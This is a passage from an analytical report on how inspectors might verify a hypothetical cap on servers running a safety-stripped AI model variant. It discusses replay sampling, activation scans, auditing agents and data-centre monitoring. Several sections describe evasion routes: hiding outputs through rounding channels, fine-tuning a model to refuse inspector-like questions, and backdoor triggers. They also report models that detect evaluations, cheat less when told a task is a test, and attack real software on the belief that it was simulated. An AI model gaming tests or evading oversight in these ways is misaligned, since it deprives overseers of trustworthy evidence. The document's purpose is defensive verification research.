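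Both conditions are doubtful when the owner is a state. NVIDIA's documentation for the H100 lists "sophisticated physical attacks" among the threats that its protections do not cover, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. A cloud customer can accept this risk because the cloud company has little reason to take its chips apart. Under the hypothetical agreement, the owner has the chips in its own building, along with laboratories, years of time and a strong motive to attack them. If it extracted a signing key, it could sign a false statement that looked like a true one. The inspector would also have to trust the manufacturer, which is awkward if the company is based in the owner's country. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees fail if someone compromises the enclave. In 2025, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published what they described as an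 early sketch of a related design, in which a server releases keys only to machines whose software matches.

### How many outputs to check

Suppose a share f of the logged outputs came from R, and replay catches every one that the inspector samples. One random sample misses with probability 1 − f, and n independent samples all miss with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

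P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If f is 1% and n is 300, P is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The number of samples needed hardly depends on the size of the log, so 300 would be enough for a million outputs or a billion.

| Share of outputs from R | Samples for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Even the larger samples take little computing power to rerun. Cankaya calculates that rerunning 3,200 typical exchanges a day with a large model would keep about three server processors busy, or at least 30 if they also had to imitate another chip's rounding. But if R serves only a small group of vetted users, it might produce a tiny share of the outputs. If it produced 10,000 of a billion daily outputs, the inspector would need about 300,000 samples. Sampling each server separately would work better. If the owner has 1,000 servers and one runs only R,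 a single output from each server is enough to find it.

The formula assumes that the inspector can judge each output correctly and individually, which is much easier with exact replay than with statistical scores. If the inspector catches only half of the sampled outputs that came from R, and f is 1%, 300 samples give a 78% chance of detection. If the test also has a 1% false alarm rate, those 300 samples will produce about three false alarms, about as many as the samples that really came from R. Averaging over thousands of tokens reduces the false alarms, but it also dilutes a few bad answers among many good ones.

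Replaying the weights would also miss a filter that someone had switched off. To cover filters, the owner would have to commit to the classifiers too and log their decisions. The inspector could then rerun a classifier on the sampled requests and check whether S answered any that the classifier should have blocked.

A match proves that the declared variant would have produced the output, but not that the variant is safe or that the log is complete. An owner who runs R on a server that keeps no log would still pass every replay.

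## Does weakening a model's safety training leave a detectable trace?

Replay verification cannot show whether S's safety training works or whether it survived the rounding that produced Q. To check this, an inspector would want a measurable pattern that disappears whenever someone weakens the model's safety training. Such a pattern would be the equivalent of SALT II's functionally related observable difference.

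Researchers have many weakened models to study. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) cites a count of 8,608 repositories of such models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Those models complied with 74 to 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19% for the originals.

### How the activation scanner works

Messenger, who works at Google Cloud, built a scanner that reads a model's activations. A safety-trained model usually reacts differently to a harmful request and a harmless one, even when the wording is nearly the same. The scanner tests this with 16 pairs of prompts for each of three concepts: harmful content, attempts to override the model's instructions, and requests the model should refuse. In one pair, the first prompt asks how to build an explosive device at home and the second asks how to build a birdhouse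 at home.

1. The scanner runs the 32 prompts through the model and records the activations at the last token of each.
2. It averages the activations for the harmful prompts, does the same for the harmless ones, and subtracts the second average from the first. The result is a direction that leads from harmless to harmful.
3. It measures how far along this direction each prompt lies, then calculates the separation between the two groups.

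separation = (μ₊ − μ₋) / s

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average positions of the harmful and harmless prompts, and s is the pooled standard deviation, which measures how widely the prompts scatter within each group. If μ₊ is 9, μ₋ is 1 and s is 2, the separation is 4. The scanner tries layers between 40 and 80% of the way through the model and keeps the one with the largest separation. A model passes if that separation is above 3.5 and gets a warning if it is between 2 and 3.5. Messenger takes anything below 2 as a sign that the model has no safety training.

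A second check compares the model with a stored record of about 50 kilobytes, made from its declared original. The model fails if its separation has changed by 20% or more, or if the cosine similarity between its direction and the original's is 0.8 or less. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. A scan takes 10 to 40 seconds on one A100 chip.

An inspector with enough access to run this scan could usually hash the weights too, so the scanner would be more useful for checking Q's safeguards than for identifying S.

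### Results on 14 small models

Messenger tested 14 models with 1 to 9 billion weights from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Seven were official releases tuned to follow instructions, two were base models, and five had been modified by other people to refuse less. To check the scanner's thresholds, Messenger set them using 13 models, classified the fourteenth, and repeated this for each model. The scanner classified 10 of the 14 correctly, or 71%. With so few models, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 42% to 92%.

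Two of the four errors may be due to wrong labels. Mistral's official 7B model had a separation of only 1.39, so the scanner put it with the models that have no safety training. It also complied with 95% of a set of harmful requests, which suggests that the scanner was right. But nobody had tampered with the model, so an inspector could not tell from a low separation alone whether the owner had removed the safety training or the developer had never done much of it.

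Across all 14 models, those with larger separations tended to comply with fewer harmful requests (correlation −0.546). Separation accounted for about 30% of the variation in compliance. When Messenger compared only the models' rank order, the correlation weakened to −0.423, which is small enough that it could be due to chance.

The measurements are also imprecise. Messenger resampled the 16 pairs 1,000 times to see how much the choice of prompts mattered. The typical 95% confidence interval was 3.36 wide, more than twice the width of the warning band, and 26 of the 42 intervals included the pass mark. The highest result, 8.37 for Llama 3.2 3B, was above its own interval of 3.64 to 7.95. Messenger attributes this to the scanner choosing the direction that best separates a set of prompts and then measuring those same prompts, which inflates the result. This doesn't explain why the two base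 models' results fell below their intervals. Messenger recommends relying on the bottom of the interval, but four of the six official models that had passed would then fall below the pass mark.

### Four kinds of modification

The models in the experiment fall into four classes, according to what happened to the separation and its direction.

| What someone did to the model | Separation | Direction compared with the original | Does the separation check catch it? | Does comparison with the original catch it? |
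|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out or removed safety training | Collapses, to between 0.5 and 1.4 | Differs widely or is absent | Yes | Yes |
| Edited the weights to suppress refusal, and the separation fell | 3.33, down from 5.67 | Similarity as low as 0.30 | Yes, with a warning | Yes |
| Edited the weights to suppress refusal, but the separation held | 4.54, against 4.66 | Similarity about 0.84 on average | No | Yes, according to Messenger |
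| Fine-tuned the model so that only its behaviour changed | 5.45, against 5.67 | Much the same | No | No |

The third row's last entry is doubtful. At the layer the scanner would normally select, the edited Gemma model's direction had a similarity of 0.83 to the original's, and its separation had changed by about 15%, both within the limits. The similarity fell below 0.8 only at some other layers, with a minimum of 0.70. An inspector could scan every layer, but would then need new limits and a new estimate of the false alarm rate.

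The model in the fourth row is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B that complied with 97% of the harmful requests. Messenger scanned it at depths from 20% to 90%, and its separation never fell below 4.01, so choosing a different layer would not have exposed the model. It apparently still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, but answers both. Messenger suspects that the fine-tuning changed how the model turns its internal state into words, but he did not test this explanation, and the training procedure isn't public.

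This is a problem for the hypothetical agreement, because R could be such a model. In an earlier experiment, Messenger rounded the original Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits, which lowered its separation from 5.67 to 5.42. The model that had stopped refusing scored 5.45. By this measure, a harmlessly rounded Q would be slightly further from S than R would be. The same reversal makes the distance between weights unreliable.

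The separation is weaker evidence than a riveted panel over a bomb bay, because a model can distinguish two kinds of request and still answer both. An owner can therefore restore the forbidden behaviour without changing what the inspector measures. A very low separation is more informative, since a model that barely distinguishes the two kinds can hardly refuse one and answer the other.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

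Messenger's scanner looks for one expected pattern. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for any pattern that fine-tuning had left. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then identified the words associated with those average differences. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included cooking terms, even though the samples were unrelated to food.

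They gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what the fine-tuning had been for. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the broad purpose for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. The best agent without the internal data reached 39%, even with 50 questions. On the ten false-fact models they checked, the method worked about equally well with the base model as the starting point, so an inspector might be able to use B as the reference.

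Six of the 33 models resembled R more than the others did. Training on bad medical advice, bad financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports had made them misbehave more generally. The agent detected the harmful training or its effects in three of the six without asking any questions.

The trace seems to come from the narrowness of the training data rather than its content. Broad fine-tuning, the kind that produces chatbots, left little or no trace. When Minder and colleagues mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data, the agents generally failed, although some models also learned the intended facts less well. An owner building R as a serious product for cyber defenders would probably train it on varied data even without trying to hide anything from an inspector.

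*Watch the Weights* (2025) compares the weights themselves and derives directions from the differences. In models trained to obey harmful requests that contain a secret trigger, one such direction cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. This could help an inspector who suspects a hidden trigger, but R needs no trigger because its owner wants it to comply openly.

It is unclear whether any of these results hold for the largest models. Messenger's largest model had 9 billion weights, and Minder and colleagues' largest had 32 billion. The base model in the earlier examples has 100 billion, and frontier models may have many more. Anthropic examines the internal state of its most capable models, but the published results concern other questions, such as whether a model internally represents its situation as a test.

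### Behavioural tests

An inspector could also ask the model for something it should refuse. Messenger tried 20 harmful requests on each model and used a program to search the start of each answer for phrases of refusal. Six of the seven official models complied with 57% of the requests or less. The other official model, Mistral's, complied with 95%, and every base or modified model complied with at least 75%. A cut-off of 65% would have sorted 13 of the 14 models correctly, including both of the modified models that passed the separation check. This is better than the scanner did, although the cut-off was chosen with the results already known.

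But those questions come from a public benchmark, so an owner could train R to refuse them. Larger tests are harder to prepare for but take longer. Messenger estimates that a standard benchmark takes 30 to 60 minutes and more than 1,000 queries, and that human testers need hours or days.

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested whether an AI agent could detect harmful fine-tuning that a model's owner had hidden. They fine-tuned OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, in eight harmful ways and five harmless ones. Some of the harmful models misbehaved only if the user wrote in a secret code or included a trigger. The agent audited each model 20 times and gave it a risk score.

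| What the auditing agent could use | Harmful models detected, with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Questions to the model before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% |
| A standard benchmark of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The fine-tuning data | 23.1% |
| All the available tools, including both models and the data | 56.2% |

The training data helped because the agent could learn the code or trigger from it and then use that code or trigger in the benchmark. A treaty inspector would have to get that data from the owner, and a deceptive owner could hand over a different set. The false alarm rate also comes from only 100 audits of five harmless models, some of which may have become slightly less safe by accident.

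Even with the best result, an accusation would be risky. If inspectors audited 1,000 declared variants, of which 20 had secretly weakened safeguards, at these rates they would correctly flag about 11 and wrongly flag about 10.

### Models that recognise a test

Senator Glenn worried that a government might test a missile below its full capacity. An AI model might also underperform when it detects a test, even without instructions from its owner.

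The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that help people oversee these models are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of evaluations to nearly the American level within a few months.

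The 96% figure measures how often the model considered the possibility, not how often it changed its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a related measure that Anthropic has published. In 43% of audit transcripts, readings of Mythos 5.2's internal state connected awareness of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36% for earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

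Models can behave worse in safety tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but describing the test's purpose changed its results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct.

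Claude Fable 5.2 may be more sensitive. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave it a task it could cheat on. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days. The added line also contained a hint about what the test measured, so the result may be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's.

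A good score could therefore mean that the model is safe or that it behaved well only for the test, but a bad score is harder to explain away. After Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during an AISI test, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. If S wrote attack code for an inspector, its owner could not simply reply that the model thought the request was unreal.

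### Could any of these measures serve as treaty evidence?

At present, none of them could by itself. Messenger describes the scanner as "not a standalone safety gate" and recommends pairing it with behavioural tests, which can catch the fourth class of modification. The pairing makes sense for a company checking a model it has downloaded. But a state could defeat both checks by fine-tuning R in a way that preserves the separation and also training it to refuse anything that looks like an inspector's question.

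Some failures would still justify a formal challenge. If a model declared as S had a separation near 1 and answered most of a set of unpublished harmful requests, the inspector would have good grounds to reject the safeguard claim. The owner might have cheated or trained S badly, and the two sides would need training records to determine which. If the model passed, the inspector could conclude only that these tests had found nothing wrong.

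Filters need separate tests because models with the same weights, such as Fable and Mythos, should have the same activations on the same input.

A trial modelled on the treaties' exhibitions would be fairer than any of these experiments. An owner could present S, Q and several versions of R at full size, unlabelled and in random order, and inspectors could try to sort them with each method. The owner should make some versions of R specifically to defeat the inspectors. Until a method passes such a trial, neither government would have much reason to use it to decide whether a server counts towards the cap.

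## Can inspectors rule out undeclared variants without learning secrets?

Black-box tests, replay and activation scans all need a model to examine, but the completeness claim, that no other variant is running anywhere, concerns models the owner hasn't shown to anyone. New START's inspectors similarly had to check the weapons in the other side's database and look for any missing from it, without learning how that side built its warheads.

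### How New START limited what inspectors saw

Each side could carry out up to ten "Type One" inspections a year at bases for missiles, submarines and bombers. It could also carry out up to eight "Type Two" inspections at places such as storage depots, repair plants and test ranges, and at sites the owner said it no longer used. *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* describes the sequence at a missile base:

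1. The inspecting side gave at least 32 hours' notice that a team was coming, without saying where it would go.
2. The team named the base within four hours of landing. An hour later at most, the owner had to stop removing missiles from the base, along with any container or closed vehicle big enough to hold one.
3. The owner brought the team to the base within 24 hours and gave it a written list of the number of reentry vehicles on every deployed missile there.
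4. The team leader then chose one missile to check, and one launcher that the owner had declared empty.

The owner had to commit to its figures before it knew which missile the team would pick. A replay scheme needs the same rule to be sound. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than declared, and all ten visits in a year went to missile and submarine bases, inspectors would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one overloaded missile.

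Before the count, the owner could put covers over the reentry vehicles that hid their design but not their number. Inspectors looked at the covers and measured any hard ones. Each inspector could then view the covered nose section for up to 15 minutes, from no more than five metres away.

A nose section might also hold decoys or ballast, which did not count as warheads. If inspectors asked about such an object, the owner had to convince them it was not nuclear, and could use a neutron detector to do so. The inspectors picked the spot to measure, and the team took two readings from between seven centimetres and two metres away. If the average was no higher than a threshold based on the natural background, both sides recorded the object as non-nuclear. Inspectors learned very little beyond whether the average exceeded the threshold.

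Inspectors could also look for weapons that should not have been there. At a missile base, they could search the maintenance facility for undeclared missiles. At an air base, they could enter buildings that supposedly held no bombers. If an "empty" launcher contained a missile, they could count its warheads and record what they found.

These rights covered only sites that were, or had once been, on the owner's list. Elsewhere, the treaty relied on satellites and on tracking weapons from the factory. The owner had to announce each new solid-fuelled missile 48 hours before it left the plant, so hiding one would probably have meant hiding its factory too.

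### Variants that never enter the log

The AI counterpart of an undeclared missile is a variant running where the inspector has no record of it. The owner could run R in an unlisted building, or on unlogged chips in a listed one. The owner could also hide R within logged capacity. For example, they could use S to answer 10,000 requests on a server in 50 minutes, log the job as taking an hour, and run R for the other ten minutes.

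Replay would miss all of these because in Cankaya's scheme, as in others, the inspector samples only from the work the owner claims to have done. If R's outputs are not in the log, the chance of detection is zero however many outputs the inspector samples.

The inspector therefore needs to compare the log with something the owner cannot edit, such as the data leaving the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing and timestamping all traffic into and out of a data centre. According to the *Summary* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, a gateway device would strip out hidden signals and send the hashes off site, and both sides would know its design. Auditors would never see the traffic itself, but they could later challenge the owner to send some of it again and check that the hashes matched.

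Together with replay, this would close much of the gap inside a listed building. Everything that left would have to match a logged job, and replay would test whether S had done that job. But R's answers might still be smuggled out inside S's. Cankaya cites research on hiding data in the small differences that honest rounding allows, and notes that statistical replay can limit this channel but can't close it. If the channel carried one hidden bit per 100 tokens, a service producing a billion tokens a day could leak 1.25 megabytes a day, enough for a lot of attack code. This is a strong argument for exact replay, which would allow no such differences.

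A data centre's power use is also hard to disguise. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used power readings to look for training hidden behind declared inference. Chips training a model together work in repeated rounds, which gives the building's power use a rhythm. In simulations, their program detected at least 96% of hidden training runs with a 1% false alarm rate. An operator who varied the work in each round to an extreme degree could hide training in up to 73% of five-minute readings, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale trials, varying the work this way also took roughly two to four times as much computing.

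That is encouraging for limits on training but helps little with enforcing the hypothetical cap. Serving R is inference, just like serving S, so it has no training rhythm to detect. The fine-tuning that produces R is training, but probably too small to stand out in a whole building's power use.

The inspector could instead compare the total energy used with the energy the declared work should have needed. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) considers having the verifier measure the expected energy use by rerunning the declared work on its own hardware, but concedes that "no verifier can do this today". Measurements on chips of the same model agreed only to within 2 or 3%, and differences in chip generation, firmware and cooling probably widen the gap. If a 3% error applied to a whole hall of 1,000 servers, 30 of them could run R without the total looking wrong.

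### Six layers of evidence

Because each measurement has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. Any one of them, if complete, could in principle confirm compliance by itself.

| Layer | What it accounts for | What the owner reveals | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Each job, through certificates that the chips sign | Records of models and data, for confidential checks | Chips that a determined state could not tamper with |
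| Taps on the network between chips | Data passing between chips, compared with the declared work | A sample of internal traffic, for confidential checks | Taps for the fastest links, and a proven way to analyse the traffic |
| Power meters and other sensors, plus reruns of declared work | The total amount of computing, within a margin of error | Sensor readings and samples of the work | Accurate predictions of how much power each job should use, and trusted chips for the reruns |
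| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about and report | What staff disclose, within agreed limits | Evidence of how well they would work |
| Interviews with staff | Violations that staff give away | Answers to agreed questions | A reliable way to recognise lies |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies and intercepts turn up | Potentially anything, without the owner's consent | Findings that other states can easily check |

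Baker and colleagues suggest analysing the owner's sensitive records on a small "trusted cluster". The inspector would supply and guard the chips, so the owner could not rig the result. The owner would control everything that left the room housing the cluster, so the inspector would learn little more than the verdict, as with the neutron threshold.

For unlisted buildings, they suggest tracking chips from manufacture to destruction and checking the location and owner of a random sample. This would still work if the owner scattered its chips over many small sites, but millions of existing chips would have to be traced first. Another option is to build chips or servers that work only with regular permission. This would stop violations as well as detect them, so a government might fear that its rival could switch off its data centres. Baker and colleagues mention requiring several parties to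 approve any shutdown.

Finding the building itself would be difficult, harder than finding missile silos by satellite. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 10,000 H100-class chips draw about 10 megawatts. At that rate, the 800 chips in a hundred undeclared servers would draw 0.8 megawatts. Between 10,000 and 30,000 labelled data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and large hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses also use power around the clock.

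The two layers that might catch a deployment as small as R's, the chip features and the network taps, both have serious problems. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security technologies. Designers often can't fix such flaws after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps can be added to existing chips, but the most thorough kind would require redesigning the hardware that connects the chips.

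Baker and colleagues say that states could "eventually" verify compliance, and their summary gives no date. The layers that rely on people need the least preparation. GPT-4 had 287 named contributors and Google's Gemini had 1,254, so a secret project of that size would have many potential whistleblowers. But R might need only a handful of loyal staff, and Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people who could talk.

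### A data centre that both sides trust

Harack and colleagues offer a simpler plan with a rough timetable. States would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in their data centres to account for what the chips had done. They would also build a data centre that both sides had verified, where the inspector could test the owner's claims by running computations on the secret weights and data without exposing them.

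Neither part exists yet at the scale an agreement would need. Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that rules on data centre computing were not yet verifiable but would be after five years of serious effort. Those five years start when governments begin the effort.

The plan by Harack and colleagues suits R better in one respect, because it covers small data centres, while Baker and colleagues cover only large-scale computing. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will learn to train large models across scattered sites, so verification has to reach small data centres too. They also assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use the same technology. Even so, a five-year estimate for a whole class of agreements is weak evidence of whether inspectors could find one server running R.

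MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which AVERI, an institute that studies AI verification, worked with Google on a confidential evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Verification was incomplete because some of Google's proprietary code remained in the system, and "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation. AVERI knowingly accepted this arrangement, but a rival state presumably would not accept it. The computing overhead was under 5%, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review.

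A registry would need less new hardware. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, recommends that developers give at least one independent body a cryptographic commitment to every saved version of a model, without revealing the model. It also recommends requiring developers to get approval before deploying any system, even for internal use. R would then need its own entry, and running an unregistered model would be a violation. The registry would reveal how many versions a developer had saved, but not their weights. Someone would still have to check the chips to find unregistered versions.

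### How much access is too much?

All these plans need the owner's consent. Daley's essay on arms control and AI, *Proving the Negative* (2026), draws on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is rare. A state must see enough to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal the rival's weaknesses, which the state could exploit in a later crisis or war.

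A deal is possible only if the least access that would satisfy the inspector is no more than the most the owner would tolerate. In early 1963, Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and Nikita Khrushchev offered three. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but Moscow saw inspectors as potential spies. The two sides disagreed about other things too, but the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that most needed inspectors. New START's covers helped by raising the owner's limit, because an owner can allow more visits if each one reveals less.

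Daley also uses work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare technologies in two respects. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a forbidden use from a permitted one. Integration is how closely the technology is tied to legitimate activity. Missile silos are distinctive and separate from civilian life. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may be full of trade secrets unrelated to weapons. If distinguishability is low, inspectors have to look closely, and if integration is high, a close look exposes a lot of information they don't need.

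Daley places large AI data centres somewhere between silos and fermenters, because they are big, power-hungry installations with many permitted uses. A served model is close to a fermenter on both measures. It is harder to inspect than the building it runs in, because inspectors need evidence from close to the weights to tell S from R. One hall may also serve hospitals, a company's research and an intelligence agency. The logs contain users' conversations as well as the owner's secrets, and *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) warns that verification may expose such data.

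The record for biological weapons is discouraging. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensive their verification was, using a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. START I scored 58.69 and New START 56.84, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. The researchers chose the weights themselves, and the scores measure the checks a treaty provided for, not how much cheating those checks caught. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores more to politics than to the danger of the weapons, since Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand rigorous checks of each other. They expect deep access to AI systems and training data to be hard to justify.

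Some governments sign arms agreements that include no checks. A separate analysis of 128 agreements signed between 1817 and 2021 found that 40% of the regulated weapons had no oversight (Alva Myrdal Centre, 2026).

### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley accepts that better technology can let inspectors learn what they need with less intrusion, as many proposals assume, but argues that the same tools also help inspectors learn things they were never meant to know. A series of summary reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is. An inspector could combine this information with satellite images and data on hiring and publications, and store it until a better AI system was available to analyse it.

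Better analysis lowers m because the inspector needs less data to detect cheating. It also lowers M because each piece of data reveals more. Under the hypothetical cap, for example, a sudden rise in the number of servers running R might reveal that the owner was preparing for a cyber conflict. If M falls faster than m, better analysis makes a deal less likely.

Daley expects a cycle in which an owner worried about spying restricts the data, leaving more doubt about compliance. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley adds that domestic opponents can use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which would require still more access. During the test ban debate, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but its importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction.

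This is an argument about incentives, and nobody has measured how fast M falls compared with m. Daley's main example is an agreement to declare large training runs, which are fairly visible industrial events. A served variant is less visible, so an inspector would need to look more closely from the start, which would probably make the problem worse.

The most direct way to protect secrets is to design checks that reveal little beyond what verification requires. Daley calls this property filterability, meaning that the owner should be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed without trusting their promise to ignore the rest. Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure in which researchers measured and reduced leakage in six bounded verification tasks. That work doesn't show that a whole inspection system could withstand a hostile state, and no filter can limit what intelligence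 agencies learn from other sources.

Repeated checks can also leak information. A single yes or no each month on whether a data centre had accounted for all its work would reveal little, but the same answer for every server every hour could show which machines were failing and when. Less frequent checks, however, would give the owner more time to load R, use it and delete it. Daley similarly argues that inspectors who detect a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the model have learned something but received no warning.

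Zero-knowledge proofs limit leakage more strictly, but *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered them for inference, and concluded that using them at the scale of frontier models still required research. Even if they were available, they would not prove the completeness claim, because a proof that S produced one answer does not rule out that R produced another elsewhere.

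Daley therefore wants the two sides to test monitoring systems together before their negotiating positions become fixed, measuring both what the systems detect and what information they leak. The Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent by developing and testing methods that later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That took two decades, which Daley considers far too slow for AI.

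### Who would do the looking?

If two states agreed to a cap, they would probably inspect each other. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, examined 99 verification mechanisms in the Alva Myrdal Centre's data and found that 58 of the 61 in bilateral agreements worked this way. States inspecting each other tended to get deep access to particular items, while international bodies tended to get broader access to whole areas. Inspectors need access to items to check that a server runs the declared variant, and access to areas to look for undeclared ones, so bilateral practice is a better guide to the first task than to the second.

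International bodies also carried out 9 of the 13 verifications that followed a challenge, though they accounted for only 21% of all the mechanisms, but thirteen cases are too few to establish much. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari warn that states tend not to use their right to challenge a suspect with a powerful patron. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. To catch a deployment as small as R's, though, the trigger would have to be so sensitive that it would also cause many pointless visits.

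All ten clauses in the data that forbid interfering with national technical means, and all seven that forbid concealment, come from bilateral treaties. Two states could similarly agree not to disguise data centres or block each other's remote monitoring, which would at least make an unlisted building harder to explain. To check what runs inside the building, they would need inspectors who could recognise a disguised workload, and such people may be hard to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million.

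## Which counting rules could an AI agreement use?

How closely inspectors need to look depends on what the agreement counts. Under the type rule, the two sides avoided arguing over what was in each silo at Derazhnya, but the Soviet Union gave up part of its allowance. The hypothetical agreement could make a similar trade, or it could count only servers running R, in which case inspectors would have to tell R from S and Q.

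### What others have proposed

Nobody seems to have published a type rule or an attribution rule for variants of an AI model. The nearest thing is a presumption in *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a report on military drones that deals with how inspectors could confirm, without reading all of a drone's software, that no AI controls its weapons. The owner would divide the software into "verification zones", which inspectors may examine, and "quarantine zones", which stay closed. Inspectors would assume that every quarantine zone contains AI until the owner proved otherwise, and that any weapon taking orders from a quarantine zone might be under AI control. The burden of proof is on the owner, as it was for SALT II's bombers. But the presumption covers only whether a machine contains any AI, not which of several similar models it runs.

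The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario describing what the group thinks governments should do, uses something closer to a discount. Its caps are measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100 chip. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, it would allow 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide for consumer services that promise to keep no record of users' conversations. Services with a partial version of that promise could use 100 million, and services without it could use 100 billion. The cap rises a thousandfold each time inspectors are allowed to see more. The plan also takes some account of what a model can do, since it lets only relatively weak models run in the most private group.

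Most other proposals count hardware or training. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) draws on the nuclear record, but mainly for AI development that uses thousands of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight later proposals, four of which cap training compute, at thresholds from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. One of the four, *A Narrow Path*, would also require a licence for changes that make a model more capable, however little compute they take. That requirement might not cover R, since a model can be trained to refuse less without becoming more capable.

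The three rules compared below are therefore new constructions. They adapt treaty practice to the hypothetical agreement, and all the numbers are illustrative.

### One fleet under three rules

Suppose the owner has 900 servers running S, 300 running Q and 40 running R, and the cap is 500. A weighted sum can express any of the rules:

count = Σ (wᵥ × nᵥ)

Here nᵥ is the number of servers running variant v, and wᵥ is the weight the agreement assigns to each server. For bombers under START I, n was the number of aircraft and w the number of warheads attributed to each.

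| | Type rule | Discount | Counting only R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a server running S or Q | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Weight of a server running R | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Count for the present fleet | 1,240 | 160 | 40 |
| Count if Q's safeguards turn out to be broken | 1,240 | 430 | 340 |
| Count after the owner switches 500 servers from S to R | 1,240 | 610 | 540 |
| What the owner saves by labelling one R server as S | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

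**Type rule.** Every server that runs any variant of B counts as if it ran R. That puts the owner 740 servers over the cap even if nobody has done anything wrong. The two states could raise the cap to 1,240 to avoid switching off a hospital's servers, but then the owner could lawfully run R on all 1,240. A type rule therefore either rations S, which the agreement was supposed to avoid, or barely limits R.

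Its advantage is that inspectors only have to count servers and never need to see the weights. Mislabelling a server gains the owner nothing, so the only useful way to cheat is to hide servers. The drawback is that the rule gives no credit for safeguards. Since each server uses up one unit of the cap anyway, its owner may as well run R on it, much as Lowenthal expected owners to load their missiles fully if every missile counted as full. The rule also favours whichever state has less civilian AI. A state with only 500 servers could run R on all of them, while its rival would have to close most of its ordinary services to do the same.

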